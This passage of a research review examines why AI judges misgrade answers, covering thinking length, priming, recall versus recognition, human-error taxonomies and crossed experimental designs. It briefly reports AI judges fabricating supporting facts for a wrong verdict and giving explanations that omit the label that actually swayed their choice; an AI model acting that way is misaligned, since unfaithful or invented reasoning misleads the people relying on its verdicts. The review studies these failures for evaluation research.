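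The length of the filler matters, apart from any effect of thinking mode itself. The model did worse when the sentence appeared only once than when it was repeated to full length. A transformer computes at every token, and later tokens can use the results, so filler allows more computation before the answer even though its words contribute nothing. For example, the model gave the wrong year for Mary Engle Pennington's induction into the National Inventors Hall of Fame when thinking was off, and also when it had the sentence once. It gave the right year with its own thinking, which only restated the question and planned a search, and with filler of the same length.

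On SimpleQA Verified, results improved with more filler up to about 2,048 tokens, then declined steadily at 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384.

The second mechanism is priming, in which recalling related facts makes the wanted fact easier to recall. To test it, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from the model's thinking, removed any that restated the question or gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking switched off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with filler of the same length. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model named the wrong king with thinking off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. It also answered correctly with thinking off when the prompt contained the facts about the earlier kings, but not when it contained filler.

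Related facts might still leak the answer indirectly, so the team tried a stricter filter that removed every fact mentioning the answer. The gain shrank but did not disappear.

Neither mechanism adds outside information, so both stay within the theoretical ceiling. This suggests that a judge checking a claim about the tenth king may benefit more from briefly recalling the neighbouring reigns than from discussing at length whether the answer sounds plausible.

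### When the related facts are invented

Priming only works well if the related facts are true, which the model cannot check by looking them up. Gekhman and colleagues took 100 samples of thinking per question and had a model with web search check every fact in them. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the final answers were right when all the facts in a sample were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. The difference was much larger on EntityQuestions, at 71.1% against 32.2%.

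Much of that difference could come from hard questions, which produce both false steps and wrong answers. The team therefore compared samples for the same question and still found a gap, though a smaller one. They measured it by fitting a line to the two accuracy rates across questions, which gave slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks because some of the rates rest on as few as ten samples, and noise in them would flatten the line even if false facts did not lower accuracy.

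Keeping only the samples whose facts were all correct raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. A developer could apply this to a judge by using a search tool to check the facts in its thinking before accepting its verdict. But a judge with a search tool could look up the disputed claim directly.

A judge may invent support for the answer it is grading, much as gpt-oss-20b made up a CV that confirmed its guess about John Mylopoulos. It could then pass a wrong answer and give detailed reasons for doing so.

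### Switching thinking on and making it longer

Most of the apparent conflict between these results and the finding that longer thinking hardly changes factual accuracy comes from what each experiment compared. Calderon and Gekhman compared no thinking with thinking, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some thinking with more.

Zhao and colleagues also ran the first comparison on six models. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 answered 20.1% of questions correctly with almost no thinking and 41.4% with an average of 477 thinking tokens. Its wrong answers fell from 24.5% to 14.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained only 2.9 points. Two small Qwen3 models gained nothing, perhaps because they had not stored the facts.

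Some of these gains come from attempting more questions. With thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct answers rose from 12.6% to 22.4%, but its wrong answers also rose, from 29.1% to 48.1%. Of the questions it attempted, it got about 30% right without thinking and 32% with it. For GPT-5, those figures are 45% and 74%, so extra attempts alone can't explain its improvement. Gains from extra attempts would probably not carry over to a judge that can't decline to answer.

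*Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) reports the same contrast between large and small changes to thinking. Forcing three open models to skip thinking lowered their scores by 6.9 points on average across two sets of trivia and search questions. Adding the words "think step-by-step" to the prompt, with thinking already on, raised scores by 0.8 points on average across four models. The same words slightly lowered competition mathematics scores for three of the four models, but only one drop was statistically significant. Ma and Hewitt conclude that models do not do their best thinking about facts by default, because their training has rewarded thinking about mathematics and code.

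They then trained gpt-oss-20b with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct trivia answers. Its recall score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on held-out trivia questions, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on real Google search queries. Its average thinking length rose only from 94 tokens to 107, and it often reached the right answer sooner. On the much harder SimpleQA, it gained only 0.6 points. Recall seems to depend more on how a model searches its memory than on how long it searches, at least when the model has stored the fact.

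That last condition also helps reconcile the results. Strong models have stored most of the facts in WikiProfile, so thinking has a lot to recover. SimpleQA is harder, and nobody has tested whether models have stored its facts, so an unknown share of the missing answers may be absent from the weights. The scoring also differs. Under Gekhman's pass@100, a model gets credit for finding the right answer once in a hundred attempts, even if it can't tell which attempt was right.

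*Thinking Inertia* (2026) found that six models often kept reasoning in their visible answers even with thinking turned off. They did this least on yes-or-no questions and more as the questions became more open. Experiments that don't check the visible answers for reasoning may therefore underestimate how much thinking contributes. This problem affects judges that return only "correct" or "incorrect" less than judges that write a critique.

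To help a judge recall stored facts, a developer should make sure that it does some thinking, which is harder with commercial models that turn thinking on or off automatically. Raising the thinking budget beyond a moderate level will probably help little.

### Recognising an answer is easier than producing it

A judge has an advantage over all the models in these recall tests, because it doesn't have to produce the answer. Calderon and colleagues measured how much this can matter with their reverse questions. Models often learn a fact in one direction and fail to produce it in the other (the "reversal curse"). Without thinking, GPT-5 answered the direct questions for 82.9% of the facts it had stored and the reverse questions for 74%. When the same questions came with four options, the reverse questions were no longer harder. Nine of the 13 models did better on them than on the direct questions,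 and the other four did about equally well on both. The models could recognize the link between the band and the bassist in either direction, but they could not always produce the band's name when given only the bassist.

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) traced the same gap through training. They taught eight open models invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease, and tested them after each pass through the data. The models learned to confirm a fact before they could produce it. When training moved on to unrelated material, their ability to produce the facts collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly. *Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) found a similar pattern after fine-tuning a model for a special subject. The model's score on open trivia questions fell from 65.03 to 43.95, while its multiple-choice scores stayed level. The open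 and multiple-choice questions came from different sets, so the scores don't show that the model could still recognise the facts it had stopped producing.

Davidson and colleagues also tested commercial models on real facts. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score 50% of the time when asked about basketball games from around 2013. When shown a score and asked whether it was correct, it accepted 80% of the true scores and rejected 88% of the false ones. If it checked a true and a false score for the same game, and the two checks were independent, it would accept only the true one 70% of the time and only the false one 2.4% of the time. If it picked at random in the remaining cases, it would choose correctly about 84% of the time, although it can produce only half the scores itself.

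More reasoning effort did not raise this overall accuracy. It made the GPT-5.4 models more likely to accept statements, both true and false, while the Gemini 3 models became more balanced. So longer thinking seems to help a judge's recognition as little as it helps recall.

The basketball test overstates a judge's ability in one respect, because the researchers made the false scores by altering the true ones. In practice, the wrong answers a judge sees come from models' failed attempts to answer correctly. A test with music charts illustrates the difference. Models were given false claims about which song held a given chart position. They rejected these claims less often when the named song had held that position a week earlier or later than when it was another song from the top ten. The models had probably learned that the song reached that position, but applied this fact to the wrong week.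 A judge that relies on familiarity will be prone to misusing facts in this way.

Whether thinking recovers a stored fact also depends on the format of judging. In a multiple-choice question, or a comparison where one of two answers is right, the judge is shown the right answer and can recognise it. A judge that grades a single wrong answer isn't shown the right one, so it must either recall it or notice that the wrong answer doesn't fit.

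Seeing an answer can also change what the judge recalls. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. This cue corrected between a fifth and a half of their errors on answers longer than one token. Some of these corrections are guesses from the hint, since anyone told that the 1900 Olympics took place in a city beginning with "P" might guess Paris. But the cue mostly corrected errors that thinking could also correct. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step, it got the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for 77% of the errors that the cue corrected, compared with 59% of all its errors.

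Incorrect first tokens changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer about as often as correct ones (78% versus 74% of the time) in a part of the experiment limited to questions where the correct token was not among the model's likely first choices. In about two-thirds of cases, the model continued the correct token with more confidence than the incorrect one, compared with half expected by chance. Its confidence therefore gave some indication of which token was correct, although the model usually followed either one.

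In that experiment the cue was the beginning of the model's own reply, whereas a judge reads the candidate answer in its prompt, where the effect may be weaker. If the candidate answer works as a cue in the same way, a correct one will help the judge recall the fact and a wrong one will lead it towards the same mistake. A judge that writes down its own answer before seeing the candidate's would avoid being misled by a wrong answer, but it would also lose the help of a correct one.

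## Do the categories used for human error fit AI judges?

Accident researchers have long sorted human errors by their mental cause. One category, the "knowledge-based mistake", is often a failure of reasoning, although its name suggests a knowledge-bound error. Anyone who applies these categories to AI judges therefore has to work out first how they correspond to knowledge-bound and reasoning-bound errors.

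### Skills, rules and knowledge

The categories go back to Jens Rasmussen, a Danish control engineer who wanted to predict how operators of automated plants would behave in rare emergencies. His *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983) distinguished three levels of behaviour. At the skill-based level, a person carries out a practised routine, such as riding a bicycle, without conscious attention. At the rule-based level, the person follows a stored procedure, which may come from experience or something like a cookbook. When no stored rule fits, the person moves to the knowledge-based level and has to set a goal, think up plans and test them against a mental model of how the system works.

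The same instrument can involve all three. An operator who keeps the needle of a flow meter on a set point is using a skill. If the reading is wrong for a closed valve, the operator follows a rule and recalibrates the meter. If the reading is still wrong, the operator has to think about what might be happening in the pipes, and may suspect a leak.

People find the last step hard. Rasmussen quotes operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified to the US Congress after the accident. One had interpreted a gauge using the emergency procedure, which covered only accidents the designers had foreseen. Another described trying to work out which procedure to follow, when nobody had written one for what was happening.

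### Slips, lapses and mistakes

The British psychologist James Reason combined these levels with the question of whether the person's actions had gone as planned. He set out the resulting scheme in the book *Human Error* (1990) and restated it in a later chapter, *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*. An error is a slip or a lapse if the plan was sound but the person didn't carry it out properly, and a mistake if the person carried out an inadequate plan.

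*Error Messages* (Darby, 2014) recounts Reason's own best-known slip. He was making tea when the cat began howling for food, and he spooned cat food into the teapot. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting to post a letter.

In a rule-based mistake, someone misapplies a good rule, applies a bad one or fails to apply a good one. Reason's example is a family doctor who assumes that a feverish child has flu because there is an epidemic, and misses the signs of meningitis. The doctor's rule is good most of the time. A knowledge-based mistake happens when there is no rule to apply. Someone whose train line has closed might work out another way home from a half-remembered map and end up further away.

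### A misleading name

The traveller with the half-remembered map lacks facts, but may also reason badly about the part they remember. Reason's knowledge-based category covers both problems. King Saud University's *Human Error Performance Levels and Error Types* (2012), a set of lecture slides on Reason's scheme, lists ten main ways to fail at the knowledge-based level, none of which is a missing fact. They include confirmation bias, overconfidence and limited mental workspace.

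Other teaching material defines the term differently. *Types of Errors*, from the patient-safety organisation the Josie King Foundation, attributes knowledge-based mistakes to "knowledge deficits". A lecture slide by Johnson lists both incomplete knowledge and workload. Reason's medical example doesn't help either. In it, a junior doctor fails to reduce the dose of an antibiotic because they don't know that patients with kidney disease need less. The doctor is missing a fact, and one sentence from a colleague would correct the error.

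The two earlier lease cases show that Reason's categories are a poor match for the distinction between knowledge-bound and reasoning-bound errors. If the judge of the crane lease has stored a false limit of twenty-four months, it has applied a bad rule by Reason's definitions, so its error is rule-based. If it has stored no limit and reasons from a general idea of what "short-term" means, its error is knowledge-based. Supplying the twelve-month limit corrects the verdict either way, so both errors are knowledge-bound. The judge that accepts eight months from April to December has a sound method but miscounts. Its error looks like a slip in Reason's terms, but it is reasoning-bound.

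Reason also classifies recall failures unexpectedly, grouping the name on the tip of one's tongue with slips and lapses, as a failure of retrieval. In Reason's studies, people recovered the missing word equally often by searching for it deliberately, by having it come to mind during a routine task, and by coming across it in an outside source such as a television programme. Deliberate search resembles a judge recalling a fact by thinking, and coming across the word in an outside source resembles a judge finding the fact in the prompt.

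### What the categories would look like in a judge

No published study seems to have applied these categories to AI judges, so the mapping below is a conjecture. Existing work applies them to people who deal with AI. *OntoPret* (2025) uses Reason's scheme to help machines interpret human behaviour, for example to tell an accidental slip from a deliberate violation of procedure. *A New Era in Human Factors Engineering* (2024) applies the three levels to people who use large AI models and may be misled by their output.

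| Category | Possible form in a judge | What should correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | It misreads an option, or argues for response A and then outputs "B" | Resampling, or a clearer output format |
| Lapse | It skips a criterion in a long marking scheme, or doesn't recall a stored fact | A reminder in the prompt, or some thinking |
| Rule-based mistake | It applies a grading rule where the rule does not hold | A rubric that states when each rule applies |
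| Knowledge-based mistake | It judges an unfamiliar kind of case from a faulty model of how things work | Facts, thinking or both |

Resampling means asking for the verdict several times and taking the majority. If a judge mislabels one verdict in ten at random, the majority of three independent samples will be wrong 2.8% of the time. But resampling doesn't correct an error that the judge repeats every time, and some errors that look like slips are far from random.

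*Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) gives an example from AI agents playing poker. The agents had to state their estimated chance of winning, restate a rule for when to fold, call or raise, and then choose. In 33.4% of the errors made by Haiku, a small Claude model, the agent gave plausible numbers and the correct rule, then chose an action that did not follow from them. For a second model, the share was 8.4%. This resembles a judge that finds the mistake in an answer and passes it anyway. Nearly all of Haiku's errors of this kind (99.5% of 218) were cautious: the rule called for a raise and the agent called, checked or folded. The stated chance of winning was seldom close to the threshold for raising, and on average was 0.19 above it. Phrases such as "a weak hand" seem to have overridden the rule. A bias this strong may well survive a majority vote, so it might be better to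 have the judge output its findings and let a program compute the verdict.

Human slips also follow patterns. About 40% of the absent-minded slips that Reason describes are "strong habit intrusions", in which a familiar routine replaces the intended one. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales drove a double-decker under a low railway bridge on a route normally driven with a single-decker, and six people died.

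The nearest evidence on rule-based mistakes comes from agents that receive "skills", files of reusable instructions for a type of task. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) examined confirmed failures that such files had caused. In 86 of them (68.8%), the file was on the right topic but led the agent to implement something badly or leave it out. Many of these agents had treated the file's defaults and examples as requirements of the task. In one spreadsheet task, the agent with the file wrote a bare ratio where the task required a percentage, while a comparison run got the percentage right. The paper recommends separating mandatory requirements from examples and optional steps. A grading rubric probably needs the same separation, since a judge may otherwise treat the features of one example answer as conditions for passing. More thinking might not prevent this error, because a judge can reason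 carefully and still apply the wrong rule.

The row for knowledge-based mistakes is the least useful, because its advice is to try everything. Existing classifications of model errors have a similar problem. *Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Across Languages* (2025) sorted wrong answers to competition mathematics problems into five types, one of which covers any answer that "lacks/misuses" a required fact, formula or theorem. The paper's example is a model that uses the formula for a circle's area to find the circumference. The label is the same whether the model didn't know the right formula, failed to recall it or misused it.

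### Plans, attention and finished work

Reason's first question, whether the actions went as planned, is hard to apply to a model. If a judge writes out its reasoning, an experimenter can treat the reasoning as the plan and count any verdict that contradicts it as a slip. If the judge outputs only "correct", the experimenter has no plan to compare the verdict with and can't tell a slip from a mistake.

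Differences in attention also make the human categories hard to apply to AI judges. Reason attributes slips largely to distraction, preoccupation and changes to a routine. In a transformer, attention is a calculation that determines how much each token contributes to the processing of another, and events outside the model's input can't distract it. If a developer sends each answer to the judge as a separate request, the judge grades the thousandth under the same conditions as the first, so remedies for human slips such as rest breaks have no obvious counterpart. Long prompts can still lead a judge to miss things, but the cause has to be established from the model's behaviour rather than assumed from the human case.

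Rasmussen's levels also depend on how a person reaches a decision, which finished work may not reveal. *Thinking is Bad* (2008) raises this objection to using the levels to classify spreadsheet errors. To tell whether someone followed a rule or reasoned from general knowledge, a researcher normally has to hear the person think aloud. An AI judge's written thinking resembles a person thinking aloud, but relying on it is risky because judges explain their wrong verdicts convincingly.

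The categories can still be useful. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses the term "cognitive errors" to describe observable flaws in AI agents, such as overlooking an important input, and to suggest hypotheses about their cause, without assuming that the agents think like people. Reason's categories could be used in the same way to describe and investigate the errors of AI judges.

Showing that an AI judge errs as people do would require more evidence. Rasmussen argued that a model of human behaviour can be validated only by its limits and errors, not by successful performance. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) compared errors in this way and found that language models' errors fell into categories in a human-like pattern, though order effects were weaker and less consistent than in people. Even so, similar proportions of errors can have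 different causes.

### The dispute over doctors' errors

Medical researchers have argued for two decades over whether diagnostic errors come from missing knowledge or faulty thinking. In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005), Graber, Franklin and Gordon examined 100 cases of diagnostic error by internists. They found the cases through autopsies, quality checks and voluntary reports, then reviewed the records and, where possible, interviewed the doctors. Ninety of the errors injured a patient, and 33 of those patients died.

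Seven cases were nobody's fault. In the other 93, the team identified 548 contributing factors, or 5.9 per case. Cognitive factors contributed to 74 cases and organisational problems to 65, so at least 46 involved both. The most common cognitive problem was faulty synthesis, or drawing the wrong conclusion from the available information. The most common single cause was premature closure, where the doctor settles on a diagnosis and stops considering alternatives. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. *Specific Disease Knowledge as Predictor of Susceptibility to Availability Bias* puts its share in Graber's study at around 3%.

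If doctors nearly always have the knowledge they need, telling them to slow down should help. Norman, Sherbino and colleagues (2014), in *The etiology of diagnostic errors*, tested this on second-year residents (doctors in specialist training) at three Canadian medical schools. They told some residents to be careful, thorough and reflective, and others to answer as quickly as possible. The careful group spent 30% more time on each case but was no more accurate. *Comparing diagnostic performance and the utility of clinical vignette-based assessment* tested first impressions against a guided search through the evidence among 393 students, residents and senior doctors. The guided search had no overall effect on accuracy either.

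Letting residents revise their quick diagnoses helped little more. In the experiment by Monteiro and colleagues, residents tended to revisit the cases that needed it, but they changed only 8% of their wrong answers. Severe time pressure did increase errors among novices in another experiment, although constant reminders that they were falling behind may also have made them anxious. The pattern resembles the one for models and factual questions, where some thinking helps and more adds little. However, 30% more time is a small increase compared with the eightfold or twentyfold increases in the model experiments. The doctors were also working from written cases, whereas a doctor who slows down with a real patient can ask another question or order a test.

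Faulty knowledge is rare in Graber's cases, which seems at odds with how little more careful thinking helps. The method may partly explain this, because a reviewer who knows that the diagnosis was wrong can easily find a flaw in the reasoning. Zwaan and colleagues gave experts case descriptions with two equally likely diagnoses and asked which biases the doctor had shown. The experts' agreement was close to zero, and they found twice as many biases when the doctor's diagnosis turned out to be wrong, although the reasoning was identical. The label "premature closure" also doesn't identify the cause of an error, since a doctor may stop early out of haste or because they have never heard of the disease they should have considered next.

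Norman (2024), in *Dual process models of clinical reasoning*, attributes errors to a lack of access to the right knowledge rather than to faulty processing. Lack of access includes failing to recall facts that a doctor has learned. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (2019) disputes an earlier version of this argument and defends teaching doctors about cognitive biases. A more recent review, *Augmentation or erosion*, concludes that biases and knowledge deficits contribute to errors to a comparable degree. The two can also occur together. *A mixed-methods exploration of cognitive dispositions to respond and clinical reasoning errors*, a study of how participants answered medical multiple-choice questions, reports biases in 59% of items and flawed understanding in 61%, so at least a fifth of the items had both.

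The remedies that worked best directed doctors to specific knowledge. Mamede, Schmidt and colleagues developed a procedure in which doctors list the features of a case, mark those that don't fit their diagnosis, and then consider alternatives. In one of their experiments, deliberate analysis helped residents only with complex cases and medical students only with simple ones. This is probably because residents already solved the simple cases without it, and students didn't know enough for the complex ones. The simple account predicts the same pattern for AI judges.

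Another experiment compared two checklists. One asked doctors whether they had considered the flaws of intuitive thinking, and the other listed 25 possible diagnoses for the case. Only the list of diagnoses significantly improved accuracy. General advice to think critically also did little for the models that He and colleagues tested.

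## How can an experiment show which cause produced a grading error?

An experimenter who wants to know why a judge erred can read its explanation, ask it to answer the question itself, let it think for longer, or give it facts. They can also combine the last two in a crossed design, which runs the judge with neither, with each alone, and with both. The evidence gets stronger in roughly that order, and only the crossed design directly tests the definitions of knowledge-bound and reasoning-bound errors. No published study seems to have used this design on judges while tracking each verdict, so the closest evidence comes from studies of models that answer questions.

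### Reading the judge's explanation

The easiest method is to collect wrong verdicts, read the reasoning behind each and label the cause. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark of user memory, did this by hand for 77 errors by one judge and 96 by another. One of the judges, POLLUX, more often gave a verdict that contradicted its own plausible reasoning. Reading is a good way to find such errors, because the reasoning and the verdict are both written down, but it can't show whether a judge never learned a fact or failed to recall it.

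*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) labels causes only for cases that at least four of five judging methods got wrong, which filters out chance errors. But in each analysis the five methods ran on the same model, so they shared its gaps in knowledge. A wrong human label would also make all five appear to err.

In medical studies, whether an error is classified as a failure of knowledge or of reasoning can depend on the reader. For *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025), eleven doctors reviewed 75 samples of a model's reasoning. The paper concludes that limited medical knowledge was the main bottleneck, but it also traces the most obvious inconsistencies to difficulty in integrating clinical information. Another reader could easily call that difficulty a reasoning failure, as Graber and colleagues did when they classified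 doctors' errors.

Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, measured how much such labels depend on the labelling procedure. Twelve models solved mathematics word problems in eleven languages, and Claude Sonnet 5 then read each solution for signs of several types of failure. In "collapse", the model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misuses it. In "drift", the early steps are sound and a later mistake spreads. Of the 1,546 failures, 50.1% showed signs of more than one type, so a program checked the types in order and assigned each failure to the first match. When the program checked for drift before collapse, the most common type changed for eleven of the twelve models. Across all possible orders, the share of failures labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%.

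Native speakers checked 179 of the solutions. They agreed with Claude almost perfectly on whether the answer was correct (a kappa of 0.932), but barely better than chance on whether a wrong answer showed collapse (0.093). Two people who independently labelled the same items agreed with a kappa of 0.659, so the category was usable. The problem was mostly the prompt, since Claude's agreement with the second reader rose from 0.147 to 0.636 when it received the instructions written for the human readers.

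Defects in the test caused some of the supposed reasoning failures. The Bengali and Chinese versions of two problems omitted the detail that certain puppies had spots. In one, the reference answer was 89%, but the correct answer to the translated question was 11%. Models that solved the translated question correctly were marked wrong, and Claude usually labelled their answers as collapse.

Even if every reader agreed on a label, the explanation might not mention what changed the verdict. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six judges choose between two answers, each with an invented label such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and then swapped the labels. On factual questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, the difference for Claude 3 Haiku was 71 points. Neither judge mentioned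 the date in its explanations for those verdicts. Gemma 3 and Qwen3 mentioned it in about half of their explanations on factual questions, yet their choices still shifted by over 30 points. Each condition had only 100 pairs and the models are now old, so the exact sizes of the shifts matter less than the finding that the explanations often omitted the date.

The experimenters found the cause of these verdicts by changing only the label. Someone reading GPT-4o's explanations might have blamed poor knowledge or poor reasoning instead. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) extends this method by hiding the label, showing the true one, swapping it or using a placebo, while keeping the evidence the same. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) uses the same idea to define a biased judge as one whose verdict changes systematically with something irrelevant while the quality of the answers stays fixed.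 It treats errors from limited knowledge or reasoning separately.

Explanations still help the experimenter decide what to test. If the judge of the crane lease mentions a twenty-four-month limit, the experimenter knows which fact to supply.

### Asking the judge the question itself

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a judge without a reference answer has to solve the question itself and compare its answer with the one being graded. If so, the judge's closed-book accuracy on the questions, $c$, measures its competence to grade them.

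To see what this implies, suppose that a candidate answer is right with probability $p$ and the judge's own answer is right with probability $c$, independently of the candidate. Suppose also that there are $k$ possible answers and that the wrong ones are equally likely. A judge that passes an answer only when it matches its own then has an error rate of

$$e = (1-c)\left(p + \frac{1-p}{k-1}\right)$$

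If each question has four options, half the candidate answers are correct and the judge's closed-book accuracy is 70%, the judge misgrades 20% of the candidate answers. In three-quarters of those errors, it rejects a correct answer because its own answer was wrong.

An experiment by Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, gives the hypothesis some support. They used HaluEval QA, which pairs each question with a correct and a hallucinated answer. A judge rejected 54% of the correct answers when it saw the question, but only 20% when it didn't. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led the judge to form its own belief about the answer and use that belief as a reference. They can't be sure, because the wording of the two prompts also differed.

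Closed-book answers are an imperfect guide to the cause of an error, though. *S2J* (2025) found that judges often misjudge problems they can solve. Conversely, GPT-5.4 recognised many basketball scores it couldn't produce. If a judge answers correctly closed-book and still gives a wrong verdict, it probably had the facts, unless it guessed. If it answers wrongly, it may have lacked a fact, failed to recall one, or made a reasoning mistake while solving the question.

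Asking the judge for the fact instead of the full solution leaves less room for reasoning errors. For example, the experimenter can ask "What is the longest lease that counts as short-term under IFRS 16?" instead of asking how to book the crane rental. The storage and recall tests described earlier can then show whether the judge has the limit stored.

Sorting questions by type is even weaker evidence of what caused an individual error, because a question's type, like its subject, doesn't determine why a model gets it wrong. *Disentangling Reasoning and Knowledge in Medical Large Language Models* (2025) used most of a set of 2,450 expert-labelled questions (1,861 reasoning and 589 knowledge) to train a classifier to sort questions from other medical tests. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), three models took the exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. Their factual correctness averaged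 72%, and their legal reasoning accuracy was below 40%. But their written decisions cited legal provisions that don't exist, so missing knowledge may explain part of the low reasoning score.

### Changing only the thinking

An experimenter can keep the prompt fixed and change only how long the judge reasons. If longer reasoning corrects more verdicts than a simple rerun does, the judge didn't need outside facts to correct the additional ones, though some of those errors may have been recall failures. The verdicts that stay wrong are harder to interpret, because the cause could be a missing fact, a bias, a wrong label or too little reasoning.

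Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, changed how models reasoned without giving them facts. They split 1,433 questions that require several facts into sub-questions and checked the splits by hand. Nine models answered each question both directly and with the sub-questions. On one of the six datasets, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-72B rose from 31.7% to 58.5%, so it must have been able to produce the facts for many of the questions it got wrong when answering directly.

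GPT-5.1 gained little from the sub-questions and lost 7.8 points on one dataset when it answered them one at a time. Planning evidently didn't limit its performance. Its remaining errors could have come from missing facts or from failing to recall facts it knew. The sub-questions also gave the models a correct plan that they would otherwise have had to work out on their own, so they provided more than extra thinking.

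### Supplying only facts

The opposite experiment keeps thinking fixed and adds information. Kumar and colleagues gave three judges 1,100 claims to verify, with and without the source document. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it passes, so guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the document and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Using Claude Opus 4.8, whose list price was 10 to 17 times that of the cheapest judge, didn't make up for the missing document.

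Since nothing else changed, lack of information must have caused many of the errors. But some source documents contain details that no model could be expected to know, so the result does not measure gaps in the judges' parametric knowledge.

The main mistake in this design is to supply a reference answer, which contains the conclusion as well as the fact. In the laptop lease example from the first section, the judge knew the rule but passed an answer of 8,000 because it hadn't counted the months. If the prompt contains the reference answer of 9,000, the judge can compare the two figures and fail the answer without counting anything. The error then looks knowledge-bound because added information corrected the verdict, even though that information only let the judge skip the reasoning it had failed to do.

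On HaluEval QA, the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither supporting facts nor a reference answer, 0.852 with the facts and 0.919 with the reference. The reference has an advantage partly because a correct candidate repeats it, so the judge only has to match the two. Kumar and colleagues consider it fairer to compare the share of hallucinated answers the judge caught, which differed little (0.882 with the reference and 0.850 with the facts). The supporting facts may also have stated some of the answers outright.

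The remedy is to give the judge a sheet of relevant facts that omits the answer. For the laptops, the sheet could include the rule that a company may charge the rent for low-value assets to expenses evenly over the lease, but it should not include the fact that April to December is nine months. Whoever writes the sheet should see the question but not the candidate answer. Otherwise they will tend to include the fact that the candidate got wrong, and its presence will give the judge a hint about the verdict.

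It is hard to keep the answer out of the sheet. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, used a strong model to write hints for weaker ones and told it not to reveal the answer. They searched the hints for the text of the correct answer and found four matches, all coincidental. But a text search can't catch a hint that makes the answer obvious in other words. For mathematics problems, the hints also described the main solution strategy, so they supplied reasoning as well as facts. A safer sheet contains only general statements that could appear in a textbook. For a question about a bare fact, such as a birthday, no useful sheet can omit the answer, but there is also little reasoning to separate from the knowledge.

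Any added text may change a judge's behaviour, so the experiment needs a control with irrelevant facts of equal length. Kumar and colleagues ran one in which the judge looked for errors in answers with a document from a different question. It found 76.1% of the errors that human annotators had marked, compared with 60.7% without a document. But the judge had become more critical of everything, and its false complaints about answers without errors also rose, from 12.4 to 20.9 per answer. With the right document, it found 92.3% of the errors and made 7.5 false complaints per answer.

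A relevant fact can also help only by drawing the judge's attention to the right issue. *Classroom Final Exam* (2026) has a control that would detect this. It breaks a worked solution into steps and gives a model either one step or only the question that the step resolves. For the crane lease, the experimenter would ask the judge about the limit for short-term leases without stating it. If the question alone corrects the verdict, the judge already had the fact stored.

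An error that remains after the judge is given the fact sheet may still be knowledge-bound. The sheet may lack the fact the judge needed, or the judge may disregard what it reads. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often disregard a reference that conflicts with their stored knowledge.

### Crossing thinking with facts

The crossed design combines the two experiments and adds their controls. Every run uses the same judge, answers and grading rules.

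| Run | Thinking | Added to the prompt | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Low | Nothing | Finds the errors |
| Rerun | Low | Nothing | Counts verdicts that change by chance |
| Thinking | High | Nothing | Measures the effect of thinking alone |
| Facts | Low | Relevant facts | Measures the effect of facts alone |
| Both | High | Relevant facts | Finds errors that need both |
| Length control | Low, then high | Irrelevant facts of equal length | Measures the effect of added text |

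The filler-text test described earlier can also control for the length of the thinking. The experimenter should count thinking tokens in every run, since added facts can change how much a model writes.

Every run has to include the answers the judge graded correctly at baseline. If the experimenter reruns only the errors, every changed verdict looks like an improvement, because a wrong verdict on a right-or-wrong question can only change to a right one.

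### Two hundred errors

Suppose that a judge grades 1,000 answers and gets 200 wrong. The experimenter runs each condition once and finds the following (all numbers are invented):

| What corrects the error | Errors | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking only | 30 | The judge had the facts but reasoned too little |
| Facts only | 60 | The judge lacked a fact |
| Either one alone | 30 | The judge failed to recall a fact, or could have worked it out |
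| Only both together | 30 | The judge lacked a fact that takes reasoning to apply |
| Neither | 50 | Bias, a different grading standard, a wrong label or an incomplete fact sheet |

A simple rerun, with nothing added, corrects 20 of the 200.

Taken at face value, 60 errors (30%) fit the definition of a knowledge-bound error and 30 (15%) fit that of a reasoning-bound one. The other 110 fit neither definition cleanly. Simpler experiments could not have separated these groups. Someone who varied only the thinking would see 60 corrections and might attribute the other 140 errors to missing knowledge, although facts alone correct only 60 of those. Someone who supplied only facts would see 90 corrections and might call the other 110 reasoning errors. The first would estimate the share of reasoning errors at 30% and the second at 55%, for the same judge and the same answers.

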